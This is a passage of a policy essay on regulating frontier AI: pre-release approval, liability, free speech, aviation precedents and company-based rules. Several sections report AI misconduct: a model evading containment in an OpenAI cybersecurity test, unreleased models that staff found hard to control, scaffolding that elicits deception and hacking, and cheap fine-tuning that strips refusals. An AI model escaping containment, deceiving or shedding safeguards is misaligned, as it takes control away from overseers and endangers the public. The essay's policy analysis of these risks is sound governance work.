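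Khan (2026) reviews the plan provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary with the same title as the blueprint, and concludes that "mandatory" here comes close to meaning "advisory". The deadline makes this worse. If CAISI has enough staff to examine two models a month and four arrive at once, two can go on sale unexamined, so the requirement is weakest when the examiners are busiest. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should instead trigger a time-limited extension, which is a clear improvement, although the same problem would return if the extension also ran out.

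The duty to publish would still put some pressure on companies. A company that ignored a public warning from CAISI would have to explain itself to its customers and perhaps later to a court, since OpenAI opposes blanket immunity for severe harms. Khan accepts that this can work for most of the framework. It fails for catastrophes such as a biological attack, because a lawsuit would come only after the harm was done.

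She also worries that Congress could cancel state laws with one vote, while CAISI would need years to develop its methods. California's SB 53, which is already in force, could disappear before anything replaced it. OpenAI's blueprint says that federal law should displace state law with the new framework "in place", which would prevent this gap if Congress followed it strictly.

### Who pays and who has the expertise

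Hassabis wants the industry to pay because testing needs scarce experts and a lot of computing power. Khan thinks matching the salaries that AI companies offer will be harder than paying for computing power, since running a finished model costs far less than training one.

Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the credit-rating system before the 2008 financial crisis, in which bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. An independent majority on the board helps, but they warn that its public members may acquire conflicts of interest over time. They would therefore have AI companies pay for shared testing tools, while money from outside the industry would fund all work on standards, meaning the definitions of "safe" and "tested". Institutions with a public-interest record, such as the research organisation RAND, would run the evaluations. They do not say who would supply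 the outside money, but writing standards probably costs much less than testing models, so a modest public grant might be enough.

They are also concerned about access, because each company now decides what outside evaluators may see, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. They would cover both funding and access in multi-year agreements, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The agreements would also cover models that only the company's own staff use.

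Khan questions whether a new private system is needed. Private assessors make sense when the government has too much to inspect, but only about five companies develop frontier models. She argues that government examiners could start sooner and would not depend on fees from the companies they assess.

CAISI's recent history is the best argument against relying on it. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to Kahn, and the administration had earlier replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. If experience at a leading AI company disqualifies a candidate, the government excludes many of the people qualified for the job. Khan would instead use recusal rules, safeguards against conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods.

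### When a voluntary test becomes compulsory

Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests are "effective and robust", on what evidence, or by when. OpenAI's condition that CAISI first have "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity" leaves the same questions open. A company that wanted to delay could keep saying that the examiners were not ready.

The vagueness has helped the Hassabis plan attract people who want opposite things. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a safety research organisation, accepts the practical case for starting voluntarily but told Fortune that there must be "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, also saw merit in the plan, but he had opposed an earlier draft executive order on voluntary reviews. Tech Policy Press reports that he feared the reviews might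 become mandatory even after officials rewrote the draft to forbid compulsory licensing. When the White House postponed that draft, Lawfare concluded that voluntary review was the "ceiling" of the administration's policy. The order President Trump issued on 2 June also relied on voluntary review.

To check whether a test works, two teams could run it separately and compare results. Researchers could also plant a dangerous ability in a model and see whether the examiners find it, or compare test results with the misuse that developers later detect. Evidence from misuse could arrive fairly quickly for cyber risk, because attacks are common. For biological weapons, everyone hopes there will never be any misuse to learn from, so a rule that requires such evidence first may never take effect where the danger is greatest.

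Nguyen and colleagues would have the body state plainly that confidence in its early results is provisional. They would also have it certify a developer's processes and continuing monitoring, because a certificate for one version of a model soon goes out of date. Legislators could require this certification before the tests are fully proven. They could also set a date on which review becomes compulsory unless they vote to postpone it, so anyone who wanted more delay would have to argue for it.

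### Altman's international body

Kahn observes that a rule about selling models in America would not stop a foreign government from building a dangerous one for its own use. A proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, might help do so. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* summarises his Financial Times article, which called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A US-led forum would set safety standards and certify countries and companies. Those that complied would gain access to frontier models and markets.

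That reward is valuable only if countries cannot get similar models elsewhere. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A country content with Chinese models would lose little by staying out, though access to the American market would still matter to companies that wanted to sell there.

Altman called for shared standards, both national and international, at the UN Security Council on 23 September and said OpenAI would slow down, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

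### What became of the Hassabis plan

The plan began with unusually wide support. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point for discussion. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Claims Journal noted that the proposal left open what the tests would involve, how the body would be funded and what the SEC would do.

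Stan writes that officials drafted an executive order, but it failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which recounts in Chinese reporting by the news site The Information, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

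The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing such a body by mid-September, and OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

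The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific standards, and certify auditors. 李 reports that the working group had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably not be in the first round of assessments. The companies have not said how the authority would enforce its standards.

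Without a government agency behind it, the authority could not legally require developers to pass its tests before release, so it could carry out only the voluntary half of Hassabis's plan. The lack of a government supervisor also makes it harder to answer criticism from smaller rivals. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere accuses the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Congress could still adopt any tests and auditor qualifications the authority produced in a later law.

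The companies do not appear to have launched the authority by early December 2026, and legislators have continued with their own plans. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI companies, and Representative Lori Trahan released an updated version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would set a federal minimum for AI rules.

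## The case against approval before release

Most people who oppose requiring approval before AI models are released would accept some other policy instead. Some want companies to disclose more, some want courts to hold them liable for harm, and others want to make society more resilient. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws that California, New York and Illinois already have on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Until this year, Anthropic supported only rules of that kind.

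The Trump administration is more firmly opposed. Its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing in July, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). (The FDA is the US agency that approves medicines.) Opposition to a particular bill does not reliably show what a group wants. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to a federal draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

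### Rules for uses instead of models

A model that can write a sales email can also write a fraudulent one, and the two requests can be identical. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use an example like this in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They conclude that the main defences against such fraud belong downstream, in email filters and web browsers. Ben Lorica, who writes a technology newsletter, takes a similar position in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026). He puts a low probability on an AI catastrophe, and his default is to apply existing laws to AI products sector by sector.

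Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can foresee during testing all the conditions in which a product will be used. Their example is a tool made by the hospital-software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospital use it missed about two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

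This example is weaker evidence against approval than it seems. Unlike a frontier model, the sepsis tool had one defined use, and Epic, its maker, had done the early testing. Outside researchers found the problem by testing the tool on another hospital's patients. An independent examiner could have done the same before Epic sold it.

Rules on how AI is used work well when the user is a hospital, a bank or an employer, because inspectors can find them and courts can punish them. Such rules do little against someone making a biological weapon, who is already breaking the law. In that case, the developer may be the only party who would obey a rule.

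Some harm also occurs before a model has any users to regulate. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier 2026) points out that in the summer of 2026, AI companies' badly designed experiments with unreleased models led to cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam 2026) draws a milder lesson from such incidents, blaming faulty test environments that long-standing cybersecurity standards would have prevented and suggesting that Congress require companies to report incidents. Approval at release would have come too late in these cases, so neither account is an argument for it, but both undermine the idea that rules on how AI is used are enough.

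### What regulators know, and how fast they can act

Lorica finds some proposals practical in principle, such as requiring developers to evaluate an internal model before using it to build the next one. But he asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model was safe enough. He also asks whether bans on self-improving AI would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline. A regulator that answers such questions too early may write a poor guess into law, which is why Amodei opposed binding rules until this year.

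When an agency guesses wrong, American administrative law makes the mistake slow to correct. The agency must usually publish a proposed rule, take public comments and respond to them before the rule becomes final. Under the major questions doctrine, it also needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher consider approval a sound policy but think these constraints would be its largest legal obstacle, because AI advances faster than agencies can write rules.

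A regulator could partly avoid the information problem by setting rules for how companies work. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that the law can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. For example, an inspector does not need to predict the next dangerous capability to check that a company isolated its test computers from the internet. However, a company can follow every procedure and still produce a dangerous model.

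### What happened with small aircraft

Aviation is the usual model for approval, and it also supplies some of the best evidence of approval's drawbacks. In the Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013, Congress found that the average small airplane in the United States was 40 years old. It blamed regulatory barriers to new designs for a lack of innovation and investment. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 411 votes to 0.

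These rules, Part 23 of the federal aviation regulations, cover airplanes with up to 19 passenger seats. They were based on designs from earlier decades and often required a particular technical solution. As manufacturers built faster and more complex small airplanes, the FAA added requirements, and makers of simple airplanes had to meet many of them too. A company using technology the rules did not cover, such as an electric motor, had to negotiate special conditions with the agency.

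Certification costs hurt small manufacturers most because they have fewer sales to spread them over. Suppose certification costs $50 million. A maker that sells 10,000 airplanes needs to add $5,000 to the price of each to recover that cost, while one that sells 100 needs to add $500,000.

Certification can also keep safety equipment out of airplanes. An angle-of-attack indicator shows a pilot how close the wing is to stalling, a common cause of small-airplane crashes. Military and large civil aircraft had used these devices for years, but cost and complexity kept them out of most small airplanes. In 2014 the FAA simplified approval by letting makers declare in a letter that their devices met an industry standard.

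The wider reform took effect in August 2017. It replaced many of the detailed design rules with performance goals and varied the requirements with an airplane's speed and number of passengers. One goal is that an ordinary single-engine airplane must not tend to depart from controlled flight by accident. Manufacturers can choose how to meet a goal, often by using an industry standard that the FAA has accepted.

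Opponents of approval can fairly cite this history as evidence that detailed rules age badly. But the FAA kept the type certificate, so even a reform meant to cut costs left approval before sale in place. The slow timetable is more worrying for AI. Congress set a deadline of December 2015 for a change that hardly anyone opposed, and the new rules took effect more than a year and a half late, which is long enough for several generations of AI models to appear.

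The comparison of costs is more favorable to AI. A developer can copy an approved model for almost nothing, so even a $50 million review would cost only 50 cents per user for a model with 100 million users. The same review would be prohibitively expensive for a company with a few thousand customers, which is why most proposals exempt small developers. The time lost could matter more than the fee. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two leading American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government.

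### Making companies pay for harm

The main alternative to approval is liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and it can use knowledge about its product that no regulator has. Andy Kessler, a Wall Street Journal columnist, believes liability is much better than regulation at making companies careful. He points to BMW and Mercedes, which won German approval in 2024 for systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road, then paused them this year. The companies cited costs, but Kessler (2026), in *The Real AI Fear*, is convinced that they feared being responsible for crashes.

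If he is right, the threat of lawsuits held back products that a regulator had already cleared. That is good evidence that liability changes behaviour, but it does not show that the paused systems were dangerous. The carmakers had also needed approval, so this is an odd example to use in arguing for liability alone.

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. An injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The defect may lie in how the maker built that particular item, in the design, or in the warnings. Copies of an AI model are identical, so most claims would concern design or warnings. In many states, a plaintiff who challenges a design must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. Someone harmed by a cyberattack might argue that the developer left out a filter that its competitors used.

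Such a plaintiff would face several obstacles:

- American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability says that it does.
- The developer would argue that the criminal who misused the model caused the harm.
- Product liability usually covers injury and damage to property, and often excludes purely financial losses.

Lawsuits over harm to minors are already testing some of these questions.

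Liability can also be strict, meaning the company pays even if it took reasonable care. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) favours strict liability because it would move the risk from society to the companies that expect to earn the revenue. Sarel's *Restraining ChatGPT* treats the choice between strict liability and negligence as separate from the choice between regulation, liability and a mixture of the two.

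The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 why a mixture of liability and regulation is often best. Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, but badly when the harm exceeds what a company can pay or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully. If a company worth $500 billion releases a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $50 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $500 billion. The company's expected loss is at most 1 percent of its own value, or $5 billion, so its incentive to prevent the disaster is a hundredth of what it should be.

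Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, suggests in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) changing the law so that people can sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". If a company's conduct caused a small disaster and could easily have caused an enormous one, a court could add damages for the larger risk. Companies would then pay for some of the danger while they still existed. The proposal depends on near misses happening before a catastrophe, and on courts estimating the chance of something that did not happen. That estimate would be at least as hard as the one a regulator would make before release.

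In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil argues that liability may be the best tool for shaping developers' decisions. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls it the most suitable tool for many AI harms. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, disagrees. According to LawAI, he thinks that judges lack the expertise to apply liability consistently and that differing state rules would hurt small developers. Others object to regulators on similar grounds. The history of small aircraft supports his concern about costs to developers. American manufacturers delivered about 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. The industry blamed lawsuits for much of the decline, and in 1994 Congress barred most claims over airplanes more than 18 years old.

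Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, wants both liability and regulation. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) objects to people on the "technolibertarian right" who use liability as an argument against regulation. It names the investor Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks, who promoted an interview in which Lonsdale did so. Marcus replies that aviation has both and needs both. He made the case for combining them at a Senate hearing in 2023, when Senator Josh Hawley suggested letting people sue AI companies because agencies "usually get captured" by the industries they regulate. Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take a decade or more. Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

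Marcus goes too far when he calls liability "pointless" without suitable regulation. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. But Marcus is right that regulation and liability can work together, provided that Congress says so. Under the federal car-safety law, meeting a safety standard does not exempt a maker from ordinary liability. For medical devices, by contrast, the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many lawsuits under state law. An AI approval law that did not settle whether approved developers could still be sued might weaken the incentive that liability provides.

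In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Darryl Slabe (2026) proposes a further penalty after the fact, through a new corporate crime for preventable harm by AI agents, the systems that carry out tasks on their own.

### Whether a licence restricts speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. If releasing a model is speech, a rule that forbids release without a licence looks like a prior restraint.

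A case from the 1990s gives the argument some support. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, but export rules required a licence. A federal district court agreed with him that software could be speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished source code, which people write and read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The case set no binding precedent. In 2023 the legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson argued that the First Amendment also protects what AI programs write, partly because people have a right to receive information and to use such programs to express themselves.

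Mark and Scher, who both work for organisations concerned with AI risk, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their meaning. They accept that it probably also protects text that people create with a model. Even so, they expect courts to allow a requirement for approval before release as an "administrative" prior restraint, a licensing procedure with safeguards against censorship.

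The leading case on such procedures is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that approved films. The Supreme Court held that the censor must go to court and prove its case, that any restraint before the ruling must be brief, and that the court must decide promptly. ARI's 72-hour emergency orders fit these requirements well. A law that let officials block a model's release indefinitely unless the developer sued would be much easier to challenge.

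The strength of the free-speech argument also depends on why the government blocks a model. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the ban targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A test of whether a model can break into computers similarly targets what the model does. Courts would be much more likely to reject a test of whether a model persuades people of false political claims, because that test would concern ideas. The speech argument is therefore weakest against tests for cyberattacks and stronger against some broader proposals. It is strongest against secrecy rules for AI research, which Mark and Scher consider presumptively unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

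### Foreign rivals

President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, "wins" (quoted in Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). People who see AI as this kind of race fear that every week an American model spends under review gives Chinese developers more time to catch up.

How far a review would set a developer back depends on its length and on what the developer may do meanwhile. If an American company is four months ahead and a review takes 30 days, its lead in products on sale falls to three months. The company also loses a month of revenue and of learning from customers, but its researchers can keep using the model and training the next one. A review that took years, as for a new airliner, would wipe out the lead. Rules that also covered use inside the company could slow its research.

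Mark and Scher argue that approval would help the United States compete by keeping valuable technology from rivals. This makes sense for open-weight models, but it is less convincing for models that stay on the developer's computers, where better security would protect the technology whether or not the model was on sale.

The administration's own conduct also weakens the argument. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes a federal framework that the government has not published. A published test with a deadline could well delay American companies less than an unpublished one.

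### Resilience in place of control

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) announced a research organisation called STABL and set out the views behind it. They accept that advanced AI is a transformative technology, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They include alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, among their defences, and they agree that slowing change "can buy valuable time".

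They reject the belief, which they attribute to many AI chief executives, that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle in society. They think the pace of change depends more on people and organisations than on what models can do. They also reject the idea, common among the industry's strongest critics, that slowing AI progress is the main way to keep people safe. They value institutions for the stability they provide, but think they need serious reform and oppose protecting them for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

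They most want resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a defence that relies on keeping them from the public would eventually fail. In the earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar criticism of licences to build or distribute powerful AI, arguing that such licences are hard to enforce and concentrate the technology in a few hands.

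This is a good argument against relying on approval alone, but a weaker one against a short delay for a particular model, because resilience takes time to build and Kapoor and colleagues accept that delay can provide that time. When they discuss medicine, they agree with people who answer predictions of rapid AI cures by pointing out that clinical trials take years, and then ask how to make drug testing faster. One could judge a delay to an AI model in a similar way, by asking how to make its tests faster.

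### A plan aimed at corporate power

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want stricter government action on AI, but on problems other than cyber, biological and child-safety risks. In *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (2026), they urge Democrats to curb the power of big technology companies, build AI that works for everyone, and put people in charge of where the technology is used. They begin by proposing that data-centre developers be required to match their power consumption with new clean energy and make yearly payments to the towns that host the centres.

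None of the three aims concerns testing models before release. The last overlaps with the view that rules should apply to how AI is used, though Schneier and Sanders seek public control, not a lighter burden on companies. They cite an October survey in which 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted stricter AI regulation. That is evidence of demand for rules in general, and those respondents may have had jobs or electricity prices in mind. In an earlier essay, *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they described publicly run AI as a complement to direct regulation of private companies, so Congress could adopt their plan with or without an approval system.

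## The case that a check at release is not enough

Aviation regulation starts before an aircraft goes on sale. A prototype needs an experimental certificate before it can fly, and FAA rules confine test flights to open water or thinly populated areas with light air traffic. A law that examined AI models only at release would have no equivalent of this, and several researchers and campaign groups think it would miss much of the danger. Some of them want extra checks before and after release. Others think the law should regulate the company that builds the model instead of the model itself.

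### Models that stay inside the company

A model that only a company's own staff use can still do harm. A spy or disloyal employee can steal its weights, or staff can misuse it. The model can also get past the controls meant to contain it, as happened during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in 2026, according to the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

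Toh (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. In September, ARI (2026) and allied groups, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

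*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and had proved difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, and employees worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical. But Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

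If companies did stop releasing their best models, a law that applied only at release would not cover them. Such a law might encourage companies to stop, because a company that expected a model to fail the test could use it privately and still earn money by selling its results. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the public received the proof without the model.

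ARI uses a fictional company, Unicorn AI, to show how a check before internal use might work. The company gives 45 days' notice before its staff start using a new model. Federal specialists have 30 days to test the model in an isolated, government-controlled environment, without the safeguards the company plans to add. They get further on hacking tasks than the company's own testers did, far enough to cross a danger threshold in the company's safety framework. Unicorn has seven days to respond with a plan, and internal use stays on hold while it reruns its tests and adds safeguards.

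Such a check would burden a developer more than a review at release would, because its researchers could lose access to the model for a month or more.

### Rules before training

David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wants governments to step in earlier still. In CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, he points out that a dangerous model still exists even if its release is banned. The developer may learn of the danger only by testing the finished model, and by then someone can steal it or release it by accident.

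His example is LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights spread online in 2023 without the company's permission. The example is imperfect because Meta had already given the weights to outside researchers. A better example of his is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, after engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look too cautious beside competitors' vehicles. The car was a test vehicle, so a check before sale would not have prevented the death.

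Janků wants governments to define which systems are too risky to develop at all, and to require safety guarantees before development begins. He also suggests that countries collaborate on AI development, which would reduce the pressure to cut corners.

Before training a model, nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, add that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training. A guarantee given before training would rest on a forecast. A rule requiring precautions is more practical, because an inspector can check before a training run starts that a company has secured its computers against theft, whatever the model turns out to be.

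### What changes after a model passes

Developers keep changing a model after its release by training it further, connecting it to new tools or letting it work for longer, and customers may change it too. Janků reports that researchers removed a model's refusals by training it on a few harmful examples, which can cost as little as $200. He also cites work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI in which scaffolding, the software and tools built around a model, brought out abilities such as deception and hacking.

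Aviation has an established way to handle such changes. The FAA treats a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on whether the aircraft is safe to fly. Every other change is major, and the maker must show that the change and the parts it affects meet the rules. Unaffected parts can usually keep their earlier approval. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again, the maker needs a new type certificate. Another company that wants to modify the aircraft can apply for a supplemental type certificate. A similar certificate would suit a business that builds on someone else's AI model.

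Sorting changes into major and minor helps only if the people who assess them hear about the important ones. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can fail. The FAA approved it as a changed version of an airliner first certified in 1967. Late in development, Boeing gave MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, more power to push the nose down. MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some FAA flight-test staff had known of the change, but key certification engineers said they had not.

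The campaign group ControlAI proposes a licence for applications built on an approved AI model, with automatic approval for those that bring no significant increase in capability. But somebody has to test each application to find out whether it does. Developers could cheaply rerun a short set of automated tests after every update and send the model back to examiners if the scores changed.

Incidents can also show that an earlier result no longer holds. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a developer prepare a "national security case" before deployment and report later incidents to a government agency, which would then help revise the developer's safety procedures.

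### A model that gains a browser and more time

Suppose that in March examiners clear a model that can write and run code on an isolated computer for up to two hours per task. In June the developer gives it a web browser and lets it work for three days. The weights have not changed, so under a law that defined a model by its weights, it would still be the same model.

| What examiners tested in March | Does the result hold in June? | Reason |
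|---|---|---|
| Answers to biology questions, without tools | Yes | The same weights under the same conditions give similar answers |
| Refusal of plain requests for help with a weapon | Partly | Web pages may contain hostile instructions, and a user can hide a harmful aim in a long task |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws in two hours | Only as a minimum | The model has more time and can look things up |
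| Staying on the isolated computer | No | The model now has access to the internet |
| Monitoring for abuse | No | The monitor must now follow three days of actions |

The extra time alone could make a break-in much more likely. If the model had a 3 percent chance of breaking into a test system in two hours, it would have time for 36 such attempts in three days. If the attempts were independent, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67 percent. The real figure would be higher if the model learned from its failures, and lower if it lacked a necessary skill that it couldn't gain with more time.

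An aircraft's type certificate includes operating limitations, such as maximum speeds and weights. An AI certificate could likewise list the tools and the longest working time that examiners had tested. Going beyond either limit would require a retest, but only in the areas that the change affected. In this example, examiners would repeat the cyber and containment tests, check the monitoring and add tests for hostile web pages. They could skip the biology questions but would need to check whether the browser let the model order laboratory supplies.

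Further training and weaker safeguards should also trigger a retest. Small updates are harder to deal with, because ten updates that each raise a test score by 5 percent together raise it by 63 percent. Each new version therefore has to be compared with the version that examiners last tested, not with last week's. Examiners could also reduce the number of retests by giving the model more time and better tools in the March test than the product had then. A safety framework from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has headings for "safety margins" and "reassessment for material changes".

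### Why a recall cannot reach an open-weight model

A retest is useful only if someone can act on the result. A developer that keeps the weights private can remove the model's browser access for every customer the same day. The developer of an open-weight model cannot, and usually does not know who has copies.

Car recalls work because registration records let the maker find most owners, and because owners want working brakes. A person who downloaded a model to build a weapon has no reason to comply with a recall. The government could still order websites to remove the weights and cloud companies to stop running them. This would reduce casual use, especially of the largest models, which need servers that few people own. But it would not stop anyone who already had a copy and suitable machines, or who used a foreign cloud company.

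Examiners would therefore have to judge an open-weight model with its refusals removed, since users can remove them cheaply. They would also have to allow for tools that others might add years later. The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among the gaps in current rules. A model acceptable behind an API could reasonably fail a test for open release.

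### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think these problems come from basing the law on the model. They would put legal duties on the company instead. Under their sample wording, the rules would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one.

Their main objection to compute thresholds is that a capable model can fall below them. They cite o1, the frontier model OpenAI released just after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, which owed much of its improvement to reasoning longer before it answered. A small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The total is also hard to define, because a regulator would have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the compute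 used to generate training data. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would avoid these problems, but it would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

Some risks do not come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that has a highly capable autonomous agent without dangerous biological data and a much weaker model with some. Each might look safe alone but could be dangerous when combined with the other. Nor would any test of a model reveal that its developer had failed to vet employees, lost a valuable algorithm to a foreign government or quietly abolished an internal safety check.

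The paper compares banks with drug makers. The law can approve each drug because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes it more dangerous. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so the law supervises the bank itself. A model that runs on its developer's computers is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on monitoring and security that the developer must keep up every day. Cars and aircraft are closer to drugs in this respect, although they need maintenance.

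Company-based rules would also avoid arguments over what counts as a new model. A developer would report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. The browser and the three-day limit would probably qualify, even if the model kept its name. This would make disputes easier to settle, but someone would still have to decide what "substantial" means.

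Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be. The duties could range from disclosure to the licences and constant inspections that nuclear plants face, so a law could regulate companies and still require a test before each release. They expect courts to recognise when a developer has split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the spending threshold. They have no good answer for dangerous models from companies below the threshold, and they say that societies would then need to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. Anthropic's framework combines the two approaches by using both compute and financial thresholds.

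### Treating AI as a hazardous material

Another group of proposals borrows from nuclear sites and disease laboratories. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal, takes its hazard levels from two existing scales. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by how far the effects of an accident could reach, from the immediate area to land beyond the site. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describes four biosafety levels, from level 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, to level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, which scientists handle in sealed cabinets or in suits with their own air supply.

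Both scales apply as soon as a facility holds the material, so a similar scale for AI would cover a model that its developer never released. The proposed levels would address weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and officials would test the levels against real incidents.

The pathogen comparison fits better than the nuclear one because a thief can make more copies of a stolen virus or a model's weights, whereas weapons-grade uranium is scarce and hard to produce. But a laboratory can identify a virus and an inspector can weigh uranium, while a model's hazard level would have to be determined through capability tests and could change if the model were given access to a web browser.

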